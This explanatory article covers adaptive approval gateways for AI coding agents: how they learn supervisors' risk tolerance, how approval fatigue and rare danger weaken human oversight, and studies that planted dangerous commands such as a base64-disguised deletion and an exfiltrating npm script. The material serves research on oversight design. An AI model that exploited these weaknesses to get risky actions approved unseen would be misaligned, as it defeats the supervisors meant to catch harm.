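# Approval gateways that change the human supervisors they learn from

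## What is an adaptive approval gateway, and how can it change its supervisor?

An adaptive approval gateway is software that checks each action an AI agent proposes, then lets it run, blocks it or refers it to a person. It adjusts these choices based on the person's past answers. An AI agent here is a large language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or send messages as well as write text. The supervisor is the person who approves or denies the referred actions. This is usually the agent's user, often a programmer who has handed over a task and wants to work on something else.

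Gateways exist because approving every action by hand is tiresome. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tells a coding agent to reorganise the code that logs users in. The job can trigger dozens of approval prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service.

Most of those prompts do not need a person. A gateway can allow the agent to read the existing login code and block it from deleting the table of users from the live database. Installing a new software package is harder to judge, because the right answer depends on the package, the project and the developer, so the gateway asks the developer. A simple gateway sorts actions using fixed rules that somebody has to write in advance. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an "approval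 gate" pattern that applies deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends whatever remains to a human. An adaptive gateway instead works out its rules from the supervisor's answers. If the developer keeps approving package installs, the gateway stops asking about them.

The gateway's choices also determine which actions the supervisor sees. Weeks of approving the actions it selects may change what a person is willing to approve, and the gateway then learns from the changed answers. Nobody has yet studied real supervisors over time as they work with a gateway that learns from them, so claims about this loop rest on models, simulations and findings from neighbouring fields.

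### Ou's model

The clearest mathematical version of an adaptive gateway comes from Changkun Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*. At each decision the gateway has a description x of the proposed action and its circumstances: the tool, its arguments, the resource it would touch, the state of the code, the task and the history of the session. The supervisor approves or denies. Ou assumes a hidden function f that gives every x a number, higher for actions this supervisor finds more acceptable, and sets the chance of approval at

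Pr(approve x) = Φ(f(x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An f of 0 means an even chance of approval, 1 means about 84%, 2 about 98%, and −2 about 2%. The formula gives a probability and not a flat yes or no, which leaves room for a developer who approves a command in the morning and denies the same command after lunch.

Ou calls f the risk tolerance function. In the everyday sense, a supervisor's tolerance is how risky an action they will approve at a given time. This corresponds to the height of f over the risky actions, so f rises there when tolerance rises.

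The gateway has no access to f. It has only the clicks, and from these it estimates f with a Gaussian process, a statistical method for guessing a whole curve from scattered observations. For every possible action, including those nobody has ever answered a prompt about, the method supplies a best guess μ of f and a variance σ² that expresses how unsure the guess is. An approval pulls the guess up, both for that action and for similar ones. A denial pulls it down. Either answer reduces the variance nearby, while far from any answer the guess stays at its starting value and the variance stays large. Yes-or-no answers rule out an exact calculation, so Ou uses a standard approximation that is cheap at the scale of a single project, some hundreds of decisions. It gives a predicted approval probability of

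p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

The denominator makes the gateway cautious. The larger the variance, the closer p lies to one half, whatever the best guess.

The gateway compares p with two cut-offs. It lets the action run if p is above the upper cut-off, blocks it if p is below the lower one, and prompts the supervisor if p is in the ask region between them. Ou expects the ask region to start wide and narrow as the supervisor answers, until 85–90% of actions run unattended and 10–15% reach the supervisor. The mathematics does not determine those figures. The same range appears in Ou's earlier blog post, *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (2026), as the target of an oversight framework from the company Galileo. In Ou's simulation, the gateway was still asking about roughly a third of actions late in the run.

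### One decision, before and after

Suppose the upper cut-off is 0.9 and the agent proposes to install a package. The gateway has a best guess of 1.5 and a variance of 1, based on a few earlier answers about similar commands. The predicted probability is Φ(1.5/√2) = Φ(1.06), or about 0.86, which is below 0.9, so the gateway prompts the developer. The developer approves this install and the next several. The best guess is now 2 and the variance 0.25, which raises the predicted probability to Φ(2/√1.25) = Φ(1.79), or about 0.96, so the next install runs without a prompt.

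The fall in variance alone would have been enough to stop the prompt. With the gateway's best guess of the action's acceptability still at 1.5 and the variance at 0.25, the probability is 0.91. Some actions never leave the ask region, though. Even when f is known exactly, a probability of 0.9 requires an f of about 1.28, so an action that the developer approves eight times in ten keeps producing prompts no matter how many answers the gateway collects. The supervisor of a mature gateway therefore sees a mix of unfamiliar actions and familiar ones they are undecided about.

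How far one answer spreads depends on a similarity score, which is the product of three parts in Ou's design. One compares the actions (same tool, overlapping arguments, equally reversible), another compares the contexts (same repository, file type or kind of task), and the third compares the dates. Because the parts are multiplied, a low score on any of them stops the spread. Approving a file write to the source code folder also counts in favour of a file write to the tests folder. Denying a database command that contains DROP, which deletes a table, counts against one that contains TRUNCATE, which empties a table. A tool with no history keeps the starting guess, which Ou sets so that the gateway asks for approval.

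The date comparison reduces the influence of older answers. Ou multiplies the similarity of two decisions by exp(−|t − t′|/λ), where t and t′ are their times and λ controls how quickly the similarity fades. If λ is 200 decisions, an answer from 200 decisions ago keeps 37% of its similarity to the present case, and one from 600 decisions ago keeps 5%. A cruder gateway could use only the most recent answers, or test for abrupt changes, such as a supervisor's move to a new codebase.

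Ou includes forgetting because tolerance drifts. Supervisors begin a project cautiously and grow more permissive as they come to trust familiar patterns. In the model, the gateway tracks this drift but does not cause it. The forgetting term depends only on elapsed time, and no term makes f depend on which actions the gateway showed the supervisor, or how many. Forgetting also lets the gateway follow a change quickly, because it discounts older and perhaps stricter answers. If the gateway helps cause the drift, faster forgetting means that it learns the results of its own influence sooner.

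### Selection and response

The gateway can shape its own evidence through two channels. One is the selection channel, which exists because the gateway gets answers only about actions it asks about. Once package installs run unattended, the developer no longer approves or denies them. If the developer then reads about a poisoned package and would now refuse most installs, the gateway has no record of the change of mind. Ou also ran into this weakness in the simulation. Blocking has the same effect in the other direction, because a supervisor who never sees a blocked action cannot show that they would have approved it. Selection can cause errors even if the supervisor doesn't change. A few lucky early approvals can push an action over the upper cut-off, and after that the supervisor can no longer correct the estimate by denying the action.

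In the response channel, the actions a gateway shows a supervisor change that person. Either the number or the mix of actions shown, together called exposure, can have this effect. *Oversight Has a Capacity*, by the independent researcher Emre Turan (2026), presents a simple model of the effect of number. Turan calls the supervisor "endogenous" because the policy for referring actions degrades the person it relies on. The simulated supervisor catches every dangerous action up to a fixed capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further referral, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 60% at the 45th referral and reaches the floor at the 65th. Turan ran this supervisor on 125 hand-labelled agent actions. When the gateway referred every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions. The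 fatigue curve was not fitted to data from people, and Turan acknowledges that the shape of the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue.

An adaptive gateway also changes the prevalence of harm, meaning the share of harmful actions among those the supervisor still sees, because it removes both the actions it predicts the supervisor would approve and those it predicts the supervisor would deny. Prevalence could rise or fall, depending on how well the supervisor's approvals track real danger, and it is not obvious whether a person would become stricter or laxer in response.

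Existing products show how much a gateway can change a supervisor's exposure to approval prompts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than in manual mode. Anthropic's rival agent, Claude Code, works nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Both products use an AI model to review actions and don't learn any individual's tolerance, but a learned gateway that reached Ou's target would also remove most of the prompts.

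Selection and response together form a loop. The developer approves package installs until the gateway stops prompting for them. The remaining prompts concern less routine actions, such as changes to configuration files and deployments to a test server. After some weeks without a mishap, the developer begins to approve these a little more readily. The gateway uses the approvals as evidence about f, raises its estimates for those actions and similar ones, and stops prompting for some of them. The remaining prompts then concern actions the developer would once have denied more often, and the process can repeat with those.

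Ou's rule explains every part of this story except the developer's growing readiness to approve, which is conjecture. Ou notes that no public dataset tracks a single supervisor's decisions as their tolerance drifts, so none can show whether the gateway caused the drift or it would have happened anyway.

Each of the two models contains half of the loop. Turan's gateway changes its supervisor but learns nothing from the answers, while Ou's learns from the answers but has no effect on the person who gives them. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) come closer to describing the whole loop. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and warn of a feedback loop in which training on human feedback reinforces degraded oversight. That loop would run through the training of AI systems, whereas the gateway's loop is shorter because Ou's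 estimate can change after a single click.

### Approval and harm

The function f predicts what a supervisor will click, so it reflects whether an action does damage only to the extent that the supervisor noticed. Turan's test set includes a command that deletes a folder of downloaded packages, which looks alarming but is harmless because a developer can download them again. It also includes a real deletion command disguised in base64, an encoding that a person cannot read at a glance. A developer who denies the harmless command and approves the disguised one teaches the gateway to do the same. The gateway would then count as accurate, because Ou scores accuracy against the approvals of a simulated supervisor. In the controlled study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands planted among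 their prompts.

People can also disagree about risk without anyone making a mistake. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the "cautious" one called 45 safe. A role-playing language model is weak evidence about real people, but the exercise illustrates why it might be useful for a gateway to learn a supervisor's personal risk tolerance, and why that tolerance cannot also serve as a measure of danger.

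Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology for decisions under uncertainty, has two terms that describe a supervisor in more detail. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of danger a person needs before denying an action, so a supervisor whose c rises approves more actions of every kind. Discrimination, d′, is how well the person tells harmful actions from harmless ones. If d′ falls while c stays the same, the supervisor approves more harmful actions and denies more harmless ones. Both changes might well happen at once in a tired developer. The gateway cannot tell them apart because it receives only a record of what the developer approved and denied.

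A rise in approvals can be justified. The agent may have improved, or the developer may have learned that a certain kind of command is harmless, and in either case the gateway should ask for approval less often. Runaway permissiveness is a self-reinforcing rise in what gets approved, without a fall in actual risk to justify it.

### How much of this exists

Few people work under a gateway like Ou's today. Of the 21 production systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed as of April 2026, 15 asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let users limit what an agent could reach, and 14 accepted written policies. Since then the big coding agents have moved towards classifiers, AI models that judge each action in the supervisor's place. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code's auto mode first applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules. It then automatically approves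 most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Codex has a set of fixed policies. It can ask before any command outside a trusted list, ask only when it needs to leave its sandbox (the walled-off part of the computer where it works), or never ask. Users can also choose whether eligible prompts go to them or to a reviewing agent.

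These gateways sort actions much as Ou's does, but they use written rules and the context of the session instead of estimating one person's tolerance from past clicks. Users can do some of that learning by hand, because every "always allow" click turns one approval into a standing rule. Wang and colleagues observe that such clicks only widen an agent's permissions, with no principled mechanism for narrowing them again. A product with fixed rules can therefore contain a slow version of the loop, in which the supervisor does the updating.

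Gateways that learn automatically are mostly research proposals. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 designs for user-level permissions and found two that update their policy from the user's choices to allow or deny actions. Neither lets users prevent or reverse the updates. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) predicts a user's decisions partly from those of similar users, so one supervisor's changed tolerance could in principle affect another supervisor's gateway. The idea has also spread beyond research prototypes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that if a user always approves web searches, the system should start approving them automatically, and Ou mentions a commercial approval service, HumanLayer, that learns from earlier decisions so that it can approve similar requests.

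*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented working example, a prototype coding agent. Its gateway scores each proposed action on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the system it could affect and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. It adjusts the weights of these features after every decision. High-scoring actions run silently, middling ones run but are listed for later inspection, and low-scoring ones trigger a prompt. Five approvals of changes to one utility file are enough to make the gateway more permissive about that file in later sessions. Learning does not change the gateway's fixed prohibitions, and developers can withdraw permissions that the system has inferred.

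Shukla and colleagues tested the prototype on two small programming tasks with 11 write operations in all. It checked in six times after training on a cautious imaginary developer and four times after training on a permissive one. In the same test, an approval rate of 90% or more also switched on a preference for fewer check-ins. The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reports for Claude Code's prompts would exceed that threshold. Each imaginary developer was a script of 20 decisions, which the researchers replayed three times to let the classifier settle. The scripted answers were the same on every pass, so the test shows that the gateway adapts to its supervisor but cannot show whether a supervisor's decisions would change in response.

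## Do people approve more as prompts accumulate?

Some evidence suggests that people approve more as prompts accumulate, although nobody has measured this under a gateway that learns. The best evidence comes from the controlled study in which testers stopped 13.6% of planted commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment, away from their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers, whom Anthropic describes as paid developers, knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

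In all, 143 testers denied the command. About 17% denied it early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of session length, so the late commands were probably no harder to recognise than the early ones.

### One planted command per tester

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the study compares different people at different points instead of tracking each person over time. The timing of the command therefore matters, but Anthropic does not say how the experimenters chose it. If they chose it at random, the earlier prompts probably caused the catch rate to drop from 17% to 5%. But if the command appeared after a fixed time, such as half an hour, people who clicked without reading would have gone through more prompts by then. The catch rate would then fall as the number of prompts rose, even if nobody's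 vigilance had changed.

Anthropic also doesn't give the size of the late group, the testers who saw the command after 50 prompts. If no group did better than 17%, the late group had at most about 300 testers, because a larger one would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. In a group of 300, about 15 people would have caught the command, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop. If the group had only 20 testers and one caught it, the evidence would be much weaker.

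Most of the failure was present early in a session, when five testers in six already approved the dangerous command. If everyone had done as well as those early testers, 17% overall would have withheld approval instead of 13.6%. The setting may explain part of this, since a developer has little to lose on a test machine. The rarity of dangerous commands may explain more of it, because people in laboratory search tasks also miss more targets when targets are rare.

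The figures also don't establish whether testers became more willing to approve everything (a change in criterion) or worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones (a loss of discrimination). That would require the rate at which they denied safe commands, early and late. If that rate fell too, it would mean their criterion had changed, while a steady or rising rate would mean their discrimination had worsened.

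People catch many more dangerous commands when they expect danger. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The players knew to expect threats, which made up about 34% of the commands. They missed about a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the blatantly destructive ones, such as a command to delete the whole disk. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of their dangerous commands. The two sets of commands differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the testers missed threats because they weren't looking for danger, not because they couldn't recognise it. The players' caution also led them, 45% of the time, to block a routine command that clears old build files.

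Within a game, the miss rate fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end. This only weakly supports an effect of accumulation, because a game averages about ten decisions and, as Wauters points out, players may have rushed as the clock ran out.

### What approval rates can show

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a similar rate for Amazon's coding agent. In one week, Kiro's command-line version stopped to ask about 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of those requests.

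We can't learn much about vigilance from either figure. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A supervisor who denies only the dangerous actions will approve 99.9% of prompts, while one who approves everything without reading will approve 100%. Most of the 3% that people deny may well be harmless but unwanted actions.

A single average also cannot show whether approvals rise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave an earlier figure of 93% for Claude Code. The later figure of 97% may not mean that people became more permissive, because the two figures describe different periods and possibly different kinds of user, since people who moved to auto mode would answer far fewer prompts.

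Comparing commands with plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't say yes to everything. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for commands as a sign of reflexive clicking. But some of the gap must come from what users are asked to approve. A developer can object to a plan because it solves the wrong problem or touches too many files, while a request to run the tests offers much less to object to.

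### Allow rules as a slow loop

Many supervisors go further and remove some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. An interpreter rule is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can do almost anything a shell command can. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off entirely.

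These rules are the slow loop that users run by hand, and they hide even the commands that a user would have denied. In Wauters's game, the command that players missed most often was "npm run analyze", which has a harmless name but runs whatever script the project's settings file contains. Here, the script sent data to an outside server. Players approved the command 64.7% of the time, even though the log above the prompt displayed the script. A developer with a standing rule allowing all such commands would not see the prompt at all. Auto mode suspends rules this broad because, as Anthropic explains, they would keep the commands most capable of doing damage from reaching its classifier.

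The growth figure does not establish that anyone's tolerance is rising, because a rule lasts until somebody deletes it, and a user who writes one usually counts from then on. If 5% of users without a rule wrote one each month, the share with a rule would climb steadily even if tolerance did not change. It would be better evidence if new users now wrote their first broad rule after fewer prompts than new users did a year ago.

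*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval, and concludes that excessive, uninformative prompts drive users to always allow actions. That explanation is plausible, but incident reports cannot show how many people faced the same prompts and kept reading them.

### The same people over months

The best longitudinal data come from a related task, code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 programmers over seven months as they reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) written by AI agents. Each programmer had reviewed at least ten, and together they had written 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each programmer's record to 36.8% in the later half, with 52% of the programmers approving more often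 and 28% less often. Over the same period, approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same repositories, so the programmers were not simply becoming more lenient about all code.

The programmers also wrote fewer comments on the code, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their experience to 0.79 in the last tenth. Those whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, because they would expect programmers who had only learned to trust the agents to keep inspecting just as closely.

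This inference is weak because the number of comments depends on how many faults the code has as well as how carefully a programmer looks for them. If the agents' code improved, even a perfectly careful programmer would approve more and comment less. All four main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge they had no measure of code quality. Among people who reviewed more than one agent, the approval rate rose by about nine percentage points for each of three agents. An improvement in just one agent is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, but several agents could have improved at once.

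Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

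Fatigue alone doesn't easily explain this, since tired people would presumably interrupt less. But an interruption is a poor substitute for a denial, because the agent may already have done the damage. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. The experienced users are also unusual, because their accounts were at most five months old, so 750 sessions means about five a day.

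### Fatigue, habit and reasonable trust

Fatigue is a loss of attention caused by making many decisions in one sitting, and it should ease after a break. Habit is approving prompts automatically as they appear. It should persist overnight but weaken when a prompt looks unfamiliar. A supervisor may also reasonably believe that most prompts are safe and that reading every one wastes time. That belief should change with the evidence and the stakes.

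For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee called reading and approving each request exhausting. Another described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and some relaxed because the agent was working inside a sandbox. Of the 107 people who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that the true share who have become less careful is higher.

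There is a good case that trust is often reasonable. OpenAI ran Codex's automatic reviewer on real requests to go beyond the sandbox, taken from its own staff's sessions, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. Kiro's new automatic check allowed about 97% of the actions it examined, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. If these systems are mostly right, a careful person would also approve most requests.

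When dangerous commands are rare, supervisors also have to read for a long time to find one. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous and a proper read takes ten seconds, they spend about 28 hours reading for each dangerous command. That time is well spent if the command would leak a company's customer records, but not if it would delete an afternoon's scratch work. However, supervisors judge the danger from the mishaps they notice, and they may never notice that a command has copied a password to an outside server.

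The drop in the tester study fits all of these explanations. After 50 harmless prompts, a person is more tired and more practised at clicking, and has more evidence that the prompts are harmless. A break before the planted command would help isolate fatigue, and a prompt with an unfamiliar layout would help isolate habit.

If fatigue is the main cause of rising approval, an adaptive gateway that asks less often gives the supervisor a rest and may make them stricter, which would work against runaway permissiveness. If trust is the main cause, a long run of harmless borderline actions could lead the supervisor to approve more of them, even if few prompts arrive each day. Both predictions are conjecture.

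Learning can also prolong the effect of a temporary lapse. A developer who approves a risky deployment at midnight because they are tired may be alert again by morning, but the gateway still has the approval on record and, in Ou's design, discounts it only gradually. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

### When rules decide which prompts appear

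A change in the prompts can also raise the approval rate, even if the people have not changed. An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) makes this problem easy to see. Its 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven overreached, for example by reading the user's bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling.

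One group approved or denied every action. In another, an AI model let eight required actions run and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participants. The last group began by setting standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

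| | Approve every action | Model filters first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreaching actions that reached a prompt | 238 of 238 | 308 of 308 | 199 of 245 |
| Share of those approved at the prompt | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, participants who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The gap with the model-filtered group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision.

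The 66.8% approval rate seems to result from filtering. Ten of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" for private information, so their likely refusals are missing from the answers to prompts. The people who did see those prompts had already chosen not to rule the actions out. An adaptive gateway creates the same problem when it blocks actions it predicts a supervisor would deny, because the approval rate for the remaining prompts can rise even if the supervisor hasn't changed.

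But filtering cannot explain the whole gap. The rules handled 46 of the 245 overreaching actions without a prompt, blocking 31 and allowing 15. Even if participants had denied all 46, their approval rate would have been 54% (133 of 245), still higher than in the other groups.

Yan does not conclude that writing rules made people more permissive. The rules determined which prompts each person saw, the analysis of approvals was exploratory, and the groups differed in several ways at once. In addition, 19 of the rule-writers were recruited in a later round that assigned everyone to that group. Excluding them gave a similar result for overall protection, so the late recruitment probably does not explain that result.

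Some participants also approved actions similar to ones they had said, just before the simulated day, that they would never allow. Among the overreaching actions that reached the rule-writers as prompts, 56 matched an earlier answer of "never", and participants approved 24 of them. The participants may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the details, but a gateway that learned from their clicks would have counted all 24 approvals as evidence of tolerance.

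The other two groups provide a cleaner comparison, because Yan assigned their members at random and everyone saw all seven overreaching actions. The model's filter raised the share of overreaching actions among the prompts from 39% to 70%, but participants did not become stricter about them, approving 46.1% with the filter and 40.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants spent only about two minutes on their decisions, so the higher share had little time to change their tolerance.

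## Do people become stricter or laxer when danger is rare?

Experiments have found both effects. People often miss a target when it is rare, and a supervisor who did the same would approve more harmful actions. But people who see fewer clear threats sometimes start to count milder cases as threats, and a supervisor who did that would deny more actions. The direction depends partly on whether people learn afterward if their decision was right. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying their results to supervisors is reasoning by analogy.

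A gateway adds a complication, because its filtering can make danger either rarer or more common among the prompts.

### How filtering changes prevalence

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. A supervisor who sees all of them faces a prevalence of 2%. Two imaginary gateways might sort the same actions like this:

| | Allowed | Blocked | Referred to the supervisor | Prevalence among prompts |
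|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway A | 850 (2 harmful) | 20 (10 harmful) | 130 (8 harmful) | 6.2% |
| Gateway B | 850 (2 harmful) | 26 (16 harmful) | 124 (2 harmful) | 1.6% |

Prevalence triples under gateway A but falls below its original level under gateway B, which blocks only six more actions, all of them harmful. Prevalence rises when a harmful action is more likely than the average action to reach the supervisor. Under gateway A, 40% of harmful actions reach the supervisor, compared with 13% of all actions. Under gateway B, the figures are 10% and 12.4%.

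If a supervisor had recognised most harmful actions and consistently denied them, a gateway like Ou's would learn to block them. It would then resemble B, and the supervisor should see few dangerous actions. If the supervisor had wavered, the predicted approval probability for these actions would stay between the cut-offs, and the gateway would keep referring them to the supervisor, as A does.

The supervisor sees fewer harmful actions in both cases, 8 or 2 instead of 20. Under gateway A, the share of prompts that are harmful triples, from one in 50 to one in 16, but the supervisor still comes across danger less often in a working week. If people judge danger by how long it has been since they last saw any, gateway A could make it seem rarer.

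Many large hospitals already filter blood samples in this way, using an automated image analyser, according to Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*. The share of abnormal samples is then higher among those that technologists see, and higher still among those that reach the pathologists they report to.

### The low-prevalence effect

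In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for a target and say whether it was there. People missed 7% of targets when the target was present half the time, and 30% when it was present 1% of the time. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota list later studies that found it with road hazards, baggage X-rays and mammograms.

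Even experts doing high-stakes work miss more when danger is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's breast screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half were cancers. The radiologists doing routine screening had missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than these six did.

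In most of these studies, rarity raises people's criterion c but leaves their discrimination d′ about the same. Both measures come from two rates. If H is the share of harmful actions that a supervisor denies and F is the share of harmless actions that they deny, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z is the inverse of the curve Φ in Ou's model and turns a share into a number of standard deviations. A supervisor who denies 84% of harmful actions and 16% of harmless ones has z-values of about 1 and −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. Another supervisor, who denies 50% of harmful actions and 2.3% of harmless ones, has z-values of 0 and −2. Their d′ is also 2, but their c is 1. The two are equally good at telling the actions apart, yet the second approves half of the harmful ones.

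Researchers in this field call a high criterion "conservative" because the person is reluctant to report a target. The term is easy to misread, since a conservative observer corresponds to a supervisor who approves more actions.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the largest synthesis, a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison was between a search task where targets appeared 1–30% of the time and one where they appeared about half the time. The criterion for reporting a target was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46; the sign is negative because the low-prevalence result was subtracted from the other). Discrimination did not change reliably.

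The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, which may be smaller than estimated. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments are a more likely cause. They also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

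Some of this shift is sensible. If harmful actions are rarer, an ambiguous-looking action is more likely to be harmless, and a person who wants to limit the total cost of their mistakes should approve it more readily. In the standard model, the criterion that minimises expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a needless denial / cost of a harmful approval)]

where p is prevalence. Suppose a harmful approval costs 49 times as much as a needless denial. With no gateway, there are 49 harmless actions for each harmful one, so the two ratios cancel and the best c is 0. For a supervisor with a d′ of 2, the best c falls to −0.58 under gateway A and rises to 0.11 under gateway B. This ideal supervisor would approve about 16% of the harmful actions they saw with no gateway, 6% under A and 19% under B. The calculation assumes that d′ stays at 2, which is generous because a gateway tends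 to remove the easy cases.

Real supervisors do not know p, however, and have to infer it from what they see.

### Prevalence-induced concept change

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found the opposite shift. In the first of their seven studies, 21 students viewed 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and judged whether each was blue. For the first 200 trials, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. That share then fell in steps to 6% for some students and stayed at 50% for the others. By the end, the students who saw fewer blue dots were calling some dots blue that they would earlier have called not blue, while the other students' judgements had hardly changed.

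The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to be consistent and offered bonuses for it. It also worked in reverse, as people called fewer of the in-between dots blue when the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%.

The last study is the closest to a supervisor's job. Levari and colleagues asked 84 students to act as members of an ethics board and approve or reject 240 short written proposals for experiments. One of the ambiguous proposals was to give participants a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually cause it. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, or roughly three of the last 72. As these proposals became rare, students in that group rejected more of the ambiguous ones. By analogy, a developer who no longer sees attempts to delete a database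 might start refusing configuration changes they used to approve.

Other evidence that this happens with written material is weaker. In *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues (2024) used the same schedule with 138 students, who judged whether written statements described part of a mental illness. The students' concept of mental illness widened as clear cases became rare, but the effect was small, and the study had only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

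### How outcome feedback changes the response

Levari's dot experiments gave people no feedback, while many of the search experiments told them after each answer whether they were right. To test whether this explained the conflict, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed the same people the same kind of dots with and without feedback. In each condition, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end, then only 10% of the next 400 did. After blue became rare, the 51 people in the analysis became less likely to call a dot blue when they got feedback and more likely when they didn't. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, produced a similar pattern.

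Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct different apparent errors depending on whether they get feedback. When targets are rare, most possible errors are false alarms, so people who get feedback mostly learn that they have reported too many targets, and they cut back. Without feedback, people may notice only that they are saying "blue" less often than before, mistake this for a change in their own standards, and compensate by calling more doubtful dots blue.

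With more realistic images, removing feedback has usually weakened the low-prevalence effect without reversing it. In the blood-cell study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 25 novices and 21 medical professionals decided whether images showed blast cells, whose presence is often a sign of leukaemia. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became more reluctant to report one if they received feedback, though the professionals' shift was smaller. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

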